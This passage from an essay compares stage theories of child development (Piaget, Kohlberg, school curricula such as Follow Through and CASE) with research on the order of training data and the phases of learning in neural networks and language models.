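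Rest's participants tended to prefer the highest-stage arguments they were shown, usually well above their own stage. Moran and Joniak found in 1979 that people favoured lower-stage arguments when these had the more complicated language, so elaborate wording could explain such preferences. A developer who trains a model on people's choices between its moral arguments could likewise reward elaborate wording instead of more advanced reasoning.

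Moshe Blatt led weekly discussions of moral dilemmas with sixth-graders, and after 12 weeks more than half had moved up a full stage. Blatt and Kohlberg published this work in 1975, along with a larger study in ordinary schools that found smaller gains. According to Crain, students in later studies usually gained a third of a stage or less, though this was still more than control groups gained.

The gains also probably did not come from hearing next-stage arguments. Berkowitz examined transcripts of Blatt's classes and found that Blatt mostly asked questions and pointed out contradictions. Few of his remarks were developed enough to score at any stage. Middle-class children gained almost as much from discussions without a leader. Pupils may have heard higher-stage arguments from one another, since classes with a wider mix of stages usually progressed more. When Berkowitz and colleagues paired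 undergraduates for five discussions, those whose partners were only about a third of a stage ahead gained most.

Later results make the next stage look even less important. *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977) found substantial progress in some classrooms but not in others. In *The effect of reflective abstraction versus peer-focused discussions*, Binfet randomly assigned 97 pupils to discuss moral dilemmas, think about them alone or take part in one of two placebo activities. Those who thought alone gained as much as those who talked. In *Moral climate and the development of moral reasoning*, a study of young offenders, Taylor found that a partner's higher-stage arguments helped only if the partner also had higher status among the inmates.

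Of these experiments, the one Lawrence Walker published in 1982 best tests the sequence itself. He chose children aged about ten to thirteen whose general reasoning and ability to see other people's points of view should have been good enough for the next moral stage. Different groups heard arguments one stage below, one stage above or two stages above their own, and he tested them soon afterwards and again some weeks later. Children in both groups that heard higher-stage arguments tended to advance, and those who advanced moved up exactly one stage. Children who heard lower-stage arguments generally did not move down a stage.

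Advocates of stages should make more of this result. Children at stage 2 who heard stage 4 arguments moved to stage 3, whereas if they had just copied what they heard, they should have begun to produce stage 4 arguments. This agrees with Kohlberg's longitudinal data, and it is harder than those data to explain by the order of people's experiences, because Walker chose which arguments the children heard. His groups were small, though, and a child on the way from stage 2 to stage 4 might well score at stage 3 after a few weeks.

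The same result weakens the case for imposing the order on a learner. Arguments from two stages above a child's own worked about as well as arguments from the next stage. The children moved through Kohlberg's stages in order even when their lessons skipped a stage, and there was no sign that hearing advanced arguments early harmed them.

### Project Follow Through

Conservation training and moral discussion each concern one kind of reasoning, but some educators have built whole curricula on Piaget's theory. The largest comparison involving one of these curricula was Project Follow Through, which the US government began in the late 1960s for children from poor families. Athabasca University's *Direct Instruction Evidence* calls its design "planned variation", in which different communities adopted different teaching models, each with its own theory and methods. The national evaluation compared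 13 models. More than 20,000 children spent four years in them, typically from kindergarten to third grade.

The Cognitively Oriented Curriculum, from the High/Scope foundation in Michigan, drew on Piaget. Children planned their own activities, carried them out and talked about what they had done, while the teacher asked questions suited to their level of thinking. In Direct Instruction, by contrast, teachers followed a script, broke reading and arithmetic into small steps, had the children answer aloud together and corrected mistakes at once. Its designers did not think a child had to reach a certain stage before learning a skill, but they were strict about teaching the skill's prerequisites first.

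Abt Associates, the company that analysed the results, reported in 1977 that Direct Instruction had done best. Its pupils came close to the national average in several subjects and did well on tests of problem solving and self-esteem. Pupils in the Piaget-based model mostly scored below comparable children outside the programme. Zigsite's *The Ultimate Rejection of Follow Through Data*, by a developer of Direct Instruction, says the evaluation showed that pupils taught this way outperformed those in every other model.

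*No Simple Answer* (House, Glass and colleagues, 1978), a critique paid for by the Ford Foundation, disputed the ranking. The main achievement test rewarded spelling, punctuation and routine arithmetic, which some models taught much more directly than others. Children did not have to read aloud, write a story or turn an everyday problem into numbers. The test of more advanced thinking resembled an intelligence test and was not very sensitive to teaching. The number of pupils in a model also affected how good it appeared, and the order changed when House and colleagues corrected for this.

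Their most important point was that results varied more between places than between models. A model that did well in one town could do badly in another, and House and colleagues found no reliable differences between models when they reanalysed some of the data. Communities had also not received their models at random, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for initial differences between the children. The US government's auditor had already warned that flaws in the original design would limit reliable conclusions about which approaches worked (GAO, 1975).

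This criticism weakens the ranking but does not reverse it. When Carl Bereiter and Midian Kurland reanalysed the data in 1981, treating each site as a single case, Direct Instruction still ranked near the top. The choice of tests may explain why the Piaget-based curriculum did not rank first, but it less convincingly explains why its pupils did worse than children who received no special programme.

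High/Scope also ran its own comparison of 68 poor children who had attended one of three preschool programmes. The groups' later school results differed little, but by age 23 those who had been in Direct Instruction had more arrests for serious crimes than those from the High/Scope programme. This is weak evidence, because the sample was tiny and the foundation was judging its own curriculum. It does illustrate that a curriculum can look better or worse depending on what is measured and when.

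### Cognitive Acceleration

A British programme had more success with Piaget's ideas. Michael Shayer had found in the 1970s that most English teenagers left school without reaching formal operations, which much of the science curriculum seemed to require. In the 1980s, Shayer and Philip Adey designed Cognitive Acceleration through Science Education (CASE) to help pupils reach that stage sooner. Pupils aged eleven or twelve had a special lesson about every two weeks for two years. In one, they blew across tubes that differed in length, width and material and worked out which of these affected the note. The teacher let them run into a contradiction, had them argue about it and asked how they had reached their answer.

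At the end of the two years, CASE pupils did better on Piagetian tests than pupils in similar classes but no better in science. A year later they were ahead in science too. Shayer and Adey reported that, two or three years after the lessons ended, the CASE pupils got better results in the national examinations at sixteen, in mathematics and English as well as science. The gains were clearest, often about a grade, among boys who had started at twelve and girls who had started at eleven.

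The improvement in English is the most interesting result for stage theory, because lessons about tubes and pendulums contain nothing that would obviously help with an essay. It suggests that the programme improved something general, which might be formal operational thought. But CASE pupils also had two years' practice in explaining their reasoning and listening to objections, and their teachers had special training. Either could improve an essay even if formal operations did not exist. The uneven results for boys and girls are another reason for caution, because a small study with many subgroups will often produce some large differences by chance.

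Smaller studies in Australia and Ireland later reported gains in reasoning. For the most rigorous trial, the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that tests teaching methods, paid independent researchers to evaluate an updated version called Let's Think Secondary Science. They randomly assigned about 50 English schools to use it or carry on as usual, and in 2016 reported no evidence that it had improved pupils' science. Supporters can fairly reply that the researchers tested pupils at the end of the programme, when the original experiment had found no gain in science either. But the claim of large and lasting benefits still depends mainly on studies by the programme's designers.

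### Inferring a theory from a curriculum

We cannot safely infer from CASE that Piaget was right, or from Follow Through that he was wrong, because a program's results depend on more than whether its theory is true. In the nineteenth century, many reformers wrongly believed that foul air caused cholera. They supported better sewers partly to remove the smell, and the sewers reduced cholera by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. A true theory can also lead to a poor curriculum if teachers find the lessons too hard to run or the theory leaves out something children need, such as practice.

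A curriculum's results are usually only weak evidence about the theory behind it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a programme like CASE had a 60% chance of raising examination marks if Piaget was right about formal operations, and a 50% chance if he was wrong, because discussion and well-trained teachers help in any case. Someone who began undecided should then be about 55% confident that Piaget was right after a success, and about 44% confident after a failure.

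A more informative experiment would give two groups the same lessons, teachers and hours, and change only the order. If the pupils who began with the supposedly advanced lessons learned less, or forgot more over the following year, that would be a reason to keep the order, although prerequisites rather than stages might explain the result. Follow Through could not provide this evidence because its teaching models differed in almost everything, and neither could Shayer and Adey's study, which compared CASE with ordinary lessons. The experiment is difficult in a school because no child can go through the same two years twice. With a neural network, a researcher can return to the same starting weights and train again on the same examples in another order.

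## Experiments on the order of training data in neural networks

Researchers have been running experiments on the order of training data in neural networks since the early 1990s. The results bear on the fourth premise of the argument for staged training, that networks learn under the same constraint as children. The first well-known experiment seemed to support this premise.

### Starting small

In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language resembling English. Such a network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a trace of the earlier words. The language had only about two dozen words, but its verbs had to agree with their nouns even across a relative clause, as in "boys who chase dog see girls".

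When Elman trained the network on the whole language from the start, it did not learn the grammar. It succeeded when he began with only simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in steps until no simple ones were left. A network trained on the whole language from the start also succeeded when Elman wiped its memory after every third or fourth word, and later less often. The second method is closer to childhood, because children hear complex sentences as well as simple ones, and their memory grows as they get older.

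In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found no need to start small. Their networks generally learned at least as well, and often better, from the full language. One difference was that in their language, certain nouns usually went with certain verbs because of their meaning. The words inside a relative clause then give clues about the noun outside it, which helps the network carry information across the clause. Simple sentences lack those clues. Rohde and Plaut also suspected that Elman's network had failed partly because its random starting weights were extremely small, which would make his result partly a product of the network's settings rather than evidence about learning grammar.

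El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) reported a larger experiment of the same type in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* They built 96 artificial languages with different word orders and trained three kinds of network on 80,000 sentences from each. In the curriculum, the networks began with three-word sentences and worked up to eight words, with a few shorter sentences mixed in to limit forgetting. The comparison networks, from an earlier study, were trained on the same sentences in random order.

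The curriculum made the networks worse at predicting new sentences of three to eight words. The results were mixed on sentences longer than any in training. The curriculum also made the networks worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Simple recurrent networks, the kind Elman used, detected a wrongly used verb 63% of the time after the curriculum and 77% after random order. These results don't support the idea that a network needs short sentences first, though a different curriculum might do better, since a short sentence isn't always simple.

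### Easy first, hard first and random

In 2009, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised the idea of training neural networks on easier examples first, which they called "curriculum learning". In one experiment, a network learning to recognise shapes did best when it spent the first half of its training on circles, squares and equilateral triangles before moving on to ellipses, rectangles and other triangles. A network trained on both sets mixed together from the start did worse, so the gain did not come only from having extra examples. In another experiment, a language model that began with the 5,000 most common words and gradually worked up to 20,000 made fewer errors by the end of training than one that started with all 20,000.

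Bengio and colleagues did not report what happens when the hard examples come first. Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tested this in 2021 with networks that classify images. They began with a small pool of examples and enlarged it during training, adding examples from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or in random order. They tried thousands of combinations of order and growth rate.

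Under ordinary conditions, the three orders did about equally well, and none did much better than normal training. Any small benefit seemed to come from gradually adding examples to the training pool. Easy-first order did help when Wu and colleagues cut training short or gave many of the images wrong labels, but neither exception requires a theory of stages to explain it. A network with little training time benefits more from examples it can learn quickly, and mislabelled examples look hard, so putting hard examples last delays training on the wrong labels.

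The network that started with the hardest examples did about as well as the others. This result is especially important for the argument from children, because a network that could not skip a stage should have learned very little from that order.

### What a fair comparison needs

A curriculum can appear to work for reasons unrelated to its order. Many curricula also leave out noisy text or repeat good text, so the comparison model should be trained on the same examples in random order, with the same amount of computing. A third model should be trained on the examples in reverse order, because sorting also puts similar examples next to each other. If starting with hard examples works as well as starting with easy ones, the easy start is not the reason for the gain.

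The learning rate is harder to deal with. It sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights, and developers usually lower it during training. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has a single weight, and that each example moves it a fraction η of the way towards the example's own value. An example's share of the final weight is then its own η multiplied by (1 − η) for every later example. With four examples, two possible schedules give these shares:

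| Schedule | 1st example | 2nd example | 3rd example | 4th example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η stays at 0.5 | 6% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| η goes 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 19% | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |

The final value depends partly on the starting value and partly on the training examples. The last example has the most influence when the learning rate is constant, but if the rate falls to zero by the last example, that example has no influence and an earlier one has the most.

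Large models show a similar pattern. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), models trained at a constant learning rate fitted the end of their training data too closely, while those whose rate fell steadily to zero did best on data from slightly before the end. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), models received the same high-quality text in different tenths of training. The best place for it depended on the learning-rate schedule and could be well before the end if the rate dropped in steps.

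The same order of training data can help under one learning-rate schedule and hurt under another. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), engineers raised the share of carefully chosen text in the last 10% of training. When the learning rate had stayed constant until then and dropped over that last 10%, this gave the best score of the four combinations they tried. When the rate had been falling gradually along a cosine curve, the model with the chosen text scored slightly lower than the model without it. Kairong Luo and colleagues reported in 2026 that putting better text later clearly beat random order at a constant rate, but lost much of its advantage when the rate declined as usual. A curriculum experiment with only one schedule can't separate the effect of the order from that of the schedule.

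### Ordering text for pretraining

Early attempts to order the training text for language models were discouraging. In *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, Campos (2021) tried ordering the text by various linguistic criteria and found no compelling evidence that any of them helped.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable recent results in *Beyond Random Sampling*. They trained more than 200 models, mostly with 0.5 billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and repeated some experiments with 1 and 3 billion weights. They sorted texts by six measures of difficulty, including length, variety of vocabulary and how far a compression program can shrink the text. Models trained with the better curricula reached the random-order model's best score in 18–42% fewer steps. The often-quoted upper figure of 45% is for reaching 99.5% of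 that score. When all the models trained on a fixed set of texts, most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curriculum helps only because it leaves the worst text until last. They trained a new model on a shuffled version of the texts that an earlier model had seen before reaching its best score. The new model did better than one trained on unfiltered text in random order, so some of the gain came from filtering. But it did worse than the model that had seen the same texts in curriculum order. Some of their other comparisons don't separate the effect of order from that of selection, because they also changed how much text came from each level of difficulty. In one arrangement, the hardest tenth of the texts supplied about a quarter of the training data and the easiest tenth less than 1%.

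Their best evidence comes from using the curriculum as a warm-up. One model was trained on 10 billion tokens ordered from less to more varied vocabulary, and another on the same tokens in random order. Both were then trained on another 10 billion tokens in random order, and the model that started with the curriculum finished 2.6% ahead. The headline gain of 3.5% came from continuing from the curriculum model's best checkpoint, not its last, so that model had skipped some of the hardest texts. Both models finished with the same shuffled text, so the constant learning rate could not favour the curriculum by giving more weight to whatever came last.

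This effect of order is real, and useful to anyone paying for the computing. But Zhang and colleagues report no run that began with the most varied vocabulary, so we don't know whether the benefit came from starting with easy text or from sorting the text at all. In another experiment, they repeated the progression from easy to hard text ten times, and a model trained this way, with compressibility as the measure of difficulty, beat the random model throughout. That would be surprising if a network had to master one stage before the next, since the training returned to easy text nine times.

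### The same phases in every order

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models for much longer. They used models with between 14 million and 1 billion weights and trained them on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained the models with up to 410 million weights on the same passages in four orders: at random, by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. They had the resources to train the 1-billion-weight model only in the random and verb orders.

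The researchers tested whether changing the order of the training text would change the phases of learning a network goes through. They recorded 14 properties of the weights during the training of the smallest models and used a statistical method to divide each run into phases. The same phases appeared whatever the order of the text, though the time spent in each varied. The networks went through the phases in the same sequence without a trainer imposing it, much as the children in Lawrence Walker's experiment moved up one moral stage at a time even when their lessons skipped one.

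The order did affect how stable training was. One measure of stability is the gradient noise scale, tr(Σ)/|*G*|², where *G* is the average direction in which the examples push the weights and Σ describes how much the individual pushes vary around it. A high value means that different batches push the weights in different directions. Random order produced higher values than the sorted orders in models with 14 to 70 million weights. In models of up to 160 million, the layer that turns the model's internal state into word probabilities deteriorated late in training under random order, but not under the sorted orders. At 410 million weights the differences were small, and the results at 1 billion gave no reason to expect a lasting advantage in large models. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these.

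Elgaar and Amiri tested a reverse order only for verb variety, in a model with 31 million weights. Starting with the most varied verbs removed the late gain in accuracy, but the final layer still ended in better condition than under random order. The word-frequency order also kept that layer stable, although it began with rare words, while a child hears common words first. Sorting therefore seems to have some effect whether or not the easy material comes first.

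### Sorting by difficulty also sorts by source

In the frequency order, much of the early text was computer code from GitHub, while medical abstracts were concentrated in the middle and general web pages near the end. The kinds of text separated this way because their average scores differ. Code contains many strings that are not in the word lists, and the scoring software gives these zero, so a page of code can score as very simple. The verb order began with web markup and lists and ended with vocabulary lists such as "beber _to drink_", which contain many different verbs. The order based on when people learn words put insurance advertisements last.

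A model trained on code first and web pages last differs from one trained on the same texts in random order both in how difficult its early texts were and in which texts it saw most recently. It may do better on questions that resemble web pages because it was trained on web pages last. Elgaar and Amiri say that their results cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of recency. Sorting the texts by difficulty within each source, while keeping the mixture of sources the same throughout training, could separate them.

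Easy text for a language model also differs from easy text for a child. The code in the Pile is relatively predictable, so models make fewer errors on it than on general web pages. If we ordered the Pile from lowest to highest model error, models would train on code before most ordinary prose.

### Mathematics, Sudoku and code

Difficulty is easier to define for problems with a right answer, so we might expect a curriculum to work best on them. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 mathematics problems, arranged at random, from easy to hard or from hard to easy. They measured difficulty in several ways, including the number of reasoning steps, how advanced the symbols were and how hard the question was to understand.

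These three measures, three models and five tests give 45 comparisons between easy-first and hard-first training. Hard-first scored higher in 25 and easy-first in 19, with one tie. The gap was sometimes large. When the problems were ordered by reasoning steps, the 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 70.9% on a test of school mathematics after hard-first training, 60.4% after easy-first and 62.5% after random order. But when the problems were ordered by symbols, the same model did slightly better on every test after easy-first training.

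It is difficult to find a rule in these results for which order works best. Each test had 512 problems, so at around 60% accuracy, two equally good models could differ by up to about six percentage points by chance. Many of the reported differences are smaller. Jia and colleagues suggest in their introduction that harder tasks often favour hard-first training, but in their results that harder tests favour easy-first. Their conclusion that no order is best in every case is much better supported.

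Ding and Ye (2026) offer an explanation for why results vary so much in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on three kinds of problem, with the same budget for each schedule. A mixed schedule went from easy to hard but replaced half the problems at each step with random ones.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
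|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye asked what happens to the easier problems while the model trains on harder ones. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient for problems at level *i*, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the error fastest. A small training step on level *j* moves the weights by −η*g*ⱼ, which changes the error on level *i* by about −η*g*ᵢ·*g*ⱼ. A step on level *i* itself would change that error by about −η*g*ᵢ·*g*ᵢ. The ratio

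*g*ᵢ·*g*ⱼ / *g*ᵢ·*g*ᵢ

thus shows how much practice at level *j* helps with level *i*, compared with practising level *i* directly. A value of 1 means it helps just as much, and a negative value means it does harm.

Practice on the hardest Sudoku puzzles continued to help a great deal with the easier ones. In mathematics and code, practice on hard problems helped much less with easier ones, so a model that had moved on needed to go back over the earlier problems. This difference makes sense because the Sudoku puzzles were ranked by their number of blank cells. Anyone who solves a puzzle with fifty blanks must at some point face one with five, so the harder task includes the easier one. A hard programming problem need not include easier ones in this way.

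This resembles Kohlberg's condition of integration, except that a trainer can measure it, and it holds for only some subjects. When Ding and Ye used the ratio to decide how much earlier material to repeat, they got better results on each task than with any of the three fixed schedules, though the gain on code was only about one percentage point.

### The four-stage GPT-2 curriculum

Fu (2025) makes a stronger claim for staging in *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?* Fu trained Cognivolve, a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2, on four sets of reasoning questions, progressing from one-step problems to ones that combine several facts. According to the abstract, this "developmentally ordered curriculum" reached the target accuracy in half the steps of ordinary training.

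By the end of training, however, Cognivolve gave the right final answer to 21% of the test questions, about a third fewer than the ordinary model's 32%. Its intermediate steps matched the reference answers only slightly more often (90% against 88%).

The claim about speed depends on a single measurement. Fu recorded accuracy every 500 steps. By the first record, both models had reached 20% and Cognivolve had also reached 30%. The ordinary model had reached 30% by the second record, at step 1,000. If one model had reached 30% at step 490 and the other at step 510, this method would also show a twofold difference. Cognivolve had reached 30% by step 500 but ended at 21%, so the later stages seem to have undone some of its learning.

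The comparison was also uneven. Cognivolve started with a higher learning rate and then lowered it, while the ordinary model's rate stayed constant. The higher rate alone could explain a quick start. Fu describes the two as having the same computing budget, but Cognivolve stopped at about 10,000 steps and the ordinary model continued to 60,000. The extra training could account for some of the ordinary model's final lead, so the experiment isn't fair evidence against curricula either. Fu says that shuffling the order of the stages produced worse results, but gives no figures.

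Fu also reports that the curriculum produced many more "specialised" attention heads, the components that relate one word to another. The final count is 4,126, but this version of GPT-2 has only 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers). Fu accepts that the counting method can inflate the numbers and recommends treating them only as relative trends, but even a relative trend is hard to interpret when the count is so far above the possible maximum.

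### Orders taken from childhood

Although Fu calls the curriculum developmental, its order came from counting mathematical symbols, sentences and steps. Most of the other orders also came from measurements of the material or the model. If one of these orders works, it does so because of what was measured, and it would work even if children didn't develop in stages.

In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) based the order of their training data on children's education. They used American guidelines for children under five and the Cambridge primary curriculum for older children to define more than 1,300 skills, then had a language model write stories, questions and instructions to teach those skills. The material is in five sets, one for children up to five and one for each of the next four years of school, ending at roughly age ten. They suggest that others could extend it to age fourteen.

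Kalyan and colleagues trained one model with 135 million weights on the sets in order of age and another on the same sets shuffled together. The model trained in order did better on tests for the later years and worse on tests for the earlier ones. They interpret its better results on the later years as a sign that progressive teaching improves generalisation, but the model may only have done better on what it had seen most recently. A model that has just finished the material for eight-year-olds should do well on tests for eight- and nine-year-olds, because the tests resemble that material. Training a model in reverse order would help to decide between these explanations. If recency is the explanation, that model should do best on tests for the youngest children and worst on tests for the oldest.

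The skills the trained model forgot most were physical development, from the set for the youngest children, and digital literacy, from the next set. Kalyan and colleagues had a language model judge which skills were prerequisites for others, and few of the later skills depended on either of these. The trained model probably keeps an early skill if later lessons happen to use it. This supports attention to prerequisites, but it counts against the idea that a lesson will last because it came at the right age. An early lesson in honesty, for example, might fade unless the later material also required honesty.

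Elgaar and Amiri also based one of their orders on childhood, using the age at which people learn words. Like their other orders, it made training more stable in small models, but it gave no consistent advantage over random order on tests of grammar. The verb order did better, with an average gain of about nine percentage points on one type of question, but this gain disappeared in the model with 410 million weights.

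The studies differ in how well they test the order itself:

| Study | What set the order | Same material at random | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Naggar and colleagues | Sentence length | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measures of the text | In some comparisons | No |
| Elgaar and Amiri | Age of learning words, word frequency, verb variety | Yes | Verb variety only, in one small model |
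| Jia and colleagues | Difficulty of the problem, or the model's uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Ding and Ye | Blank cells, reasoning steps or another model's pass rate | Random sample, equal budget | No |
| Fu | Counts of symbols, sentences and steps | Yes, but with other settings changed | No |
| Kalyan and colleagues | Guidelines and school curricula for children | Yes | No |

Neither study with an order from childhood tried that order in reverse.

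### The BabyLM competitions

If a childlike order of training data helps anywhere, it should help in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition in which teams train language models on no more text than a child might hear or read. The main limit is 100 million words. Entrants often know a good deal about language acquisition, and the limited text gives them a strong reason to use it efficiently.

Curricula were popular in the first BabyLM competition, held in 2023, but *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that they were largely unsuccessful, with modest improvements in some cases. A curriculum was again the most common approach two years later, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The most effective entries instead changed the model's architecture, training objective or training procedure.

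A competition isn't a controlled experiment, since the teams differ in skill and much else. A curriculum could also help slightly without producing a winning entry. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), one of the top teams trained its model on sequences of up to 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, and finally the full text. This curriculum raised the average score on language understanding to 60.99, from 59.70 for an otherwise similar model without one.

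## The order in which networks learn without a planned curriculum

Developers usually shuffle the text they use to train a language model, but the model still learns some things before others. Researchers can follow its progress by saving copies during training, known as checkpoints, and testing each one. Because they only observe the training, they can't tell whether another order would have worked better, but they can find out whether networks have an order of their own and whether it resembles the order in children. People who argue for staged training take both for granted when they assume that networks learn under the same constraint as children.

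### Which skills appear first

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, on 91 short tasks. Fifty-three of the tasks were simple, such as copying a string of letters, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires adding the ending and putting the word in capitals. In the main analysis, they counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint at which the model got more than 80% of the answers right.

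They then ranked the tasks by when each model acquired them and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two models acquired the skills in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Correlations across the 45 pairs of models ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. Even Amber and Crystal, whose developers used very different mixtures of ordinary text and computer code, had a correlation of .87.

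The combined tasks fitted the expected order less well. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it learned the combined task before one component (a weak inversion), and in three cases before both (a strong inversion). If the components were true prerequisites, there would be no inversions.

Brainerd would have suspected the tests, and he might have been right. All three strong inversions involved giving a first letter. In Liu and colleagues' printed example of the simple version, the model gets a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree". The combined tasks start from a single word, which may be easier. A model may also have learned "RUNNING" as a word in its own right and never needed the two steps. On the other hand, the 54 orderly cases include ties, and with only about 20 checkpoints per model, a tie may be an undetected inversion.

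The agreement between models also depends on what counts as acquiring a skill. When Liu and colleagues used the first checkpoint at which a model reached half its own best score, the mean correlation fell to .53, and to .50 when they used 80% of the best score. The least similar pair of models then had a correlation of only .08. Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed threshold because a model that never gets more than 10% right would otherwise count as having acquired the skill at 5%, even though it plainly can't do the task.

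That is a good reason, but a fixed threshold can create an order where there is none. Suppose two skills improve steadily from zero over the same period, one to 100% and the other to 85%. The first passes 80% when training is 80% complete, and the second when it is 94% complete, so one seems to follow the other even though they developed together. Some of the similarity in the order across models therefore probably reflects which tasks are hard.

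Liu and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activity on each task. Tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curve of a combined task they had left out, accounting for 68–84% of its variation on average. This is some evidence that related abilities share a structure, though it fits Case's separate structures for number and space better than one structure for a whole stage. The predictions were much less accurate when they were based only on the simple tasks, which suggests that models must learn to combine skills in addition to learning the skills themselves.

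### From common words to longer phrases

Results from a set of chosen tasks depend on who chose the tasks. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) instead measured the probability that models gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. They compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Some models were transformers, the usual design for language models, and others used two quite different designs, Mamba and RWKV.

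All the models went through the same three phases. In the first, the probability a model gave a word depended mainly on how common the word was, so "the" was likely almost anywhere. In the second, frequency mattered less and the preceding words mattered more, and the models learned pairs of words before longer sequences. In the third, the balance between frequency and preceding words settled. Larger models reached the phases earlier in one family but later in another.

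Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the phases come mainly from the task of predicting the next word. This is plausible because the frequency of a word helps with every prediction and requires no context, whereas any particular five-word phrase is rare and takes much more text to learn. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and had little training, so larger ones might behave differently. Late in training, the models still had some of their early habit of giving common words too much probability, much as childhood intuitions still slow down adults who have learned the science.

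In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with only 3 million weights and repeatedly estimated its "local learning coefficient", which is low when the weights can vary in many ways without increasing the error and high when they must be set precisely. They marked the end of a stage wherever this number levelled off for a while, and checked what the model had learned only after they had marked the stages.

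| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word fragment usually follows which |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, and how to use a fragment's position |
| 6,500–17,000 (two stages) | To find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predict whatever followed it then |
| 17,000–50,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find |

This partly meets Brainerd's demand for independent evidence of a stage. Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions in other training runs, though they don't claim that all transformers develop this way. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used another method to follow the same small model and found that four training runs developed very similarly.

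The parts of the network that would later find repeated fragments began to work together in the second stage, before this had any measurable effect on the output. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes something similar in a 7-billion-weight model, which began to organise questions about people by the order in which the text had mentioned those people before it could use that order to answer. A capability gate that tests only a model's answers could therefore miss an ability that is already developing.

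Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small network to work out a numerical rule from examples. In its third and fourth stages, the network kept improving on typical numbers but got worse on unusually large ones. This differs from Piaget's theory, in which a later stage keeps what the earlier ones achieved.

### How smooth training can produce sudden steps

Each training step changes the weights only slightly, so sudden improvements need an explanation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found one by studying a network simple enough to solve with pen and paper. The network has two layers of weights, and its output is the input multiplied by each layer in turn.

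Suppose that the training data contain a pattern linking inputs to outputs, with strength *s*. The network represents the pattern by multiplying a weight *a* in the first layer by a weight *b* in the second, so the product *u* = *ab* measures how much it has learned. Training reduces the squared error (*s* − *ab*)², which changes the weights at the rates

τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*),

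where τ sets the time scale. Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other one, so when both are tiny, neither can grow quickly. If the two are equal, the product follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

Learning is slow while *u* is near zero, speeds up, and slows again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from *u*₀, the pattern reaches half its full strength after

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[(*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀].

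With *u*₀ = 0.01, the network takes about 0.75τ to learn half of a pattern of strength 4 and 2.30τ to learn half of one of strength 1. When it has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned only about 7% of the weak one. The same equation applies throughout, and no teacher has put the strong pattern first. But because the error drops, stays almost level and then drops again, an observer might well conclude that the network had passed from one stage to the next.

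The order depends on having two layers. With a single layer starting from zero, the equation would be τ d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*, and both patterns would reach half strength at the same time, after about 0.69τ.

The steps look more sudden when the starting weights are smaller. If *u*₀ is a millionth instead of a hundredth, the two patterns reach half strength after 1.90τ and 6.91τ. The wait before each rise is longer, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes no longer than before.

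Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this explanation to several other kinds of network, including simplified versions of the attention used in transformers. In their account, a network stays for a while near the best solution a smaller network could reach, then starts to use one more unit and improves quickly. They also point out that the same kinds of network can learn smoothly from different data or starting weights.

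We can't conclude that the steps in large language models arise in just this way. Saxe and colleagues found that their equation also approximated the learning of a more realistic network, but they expected this to depend on the problem. Still, sudden progress alone doesn't show that a learner has reorganised its thinking in Piaget's sense.

### Children's order and the models' order

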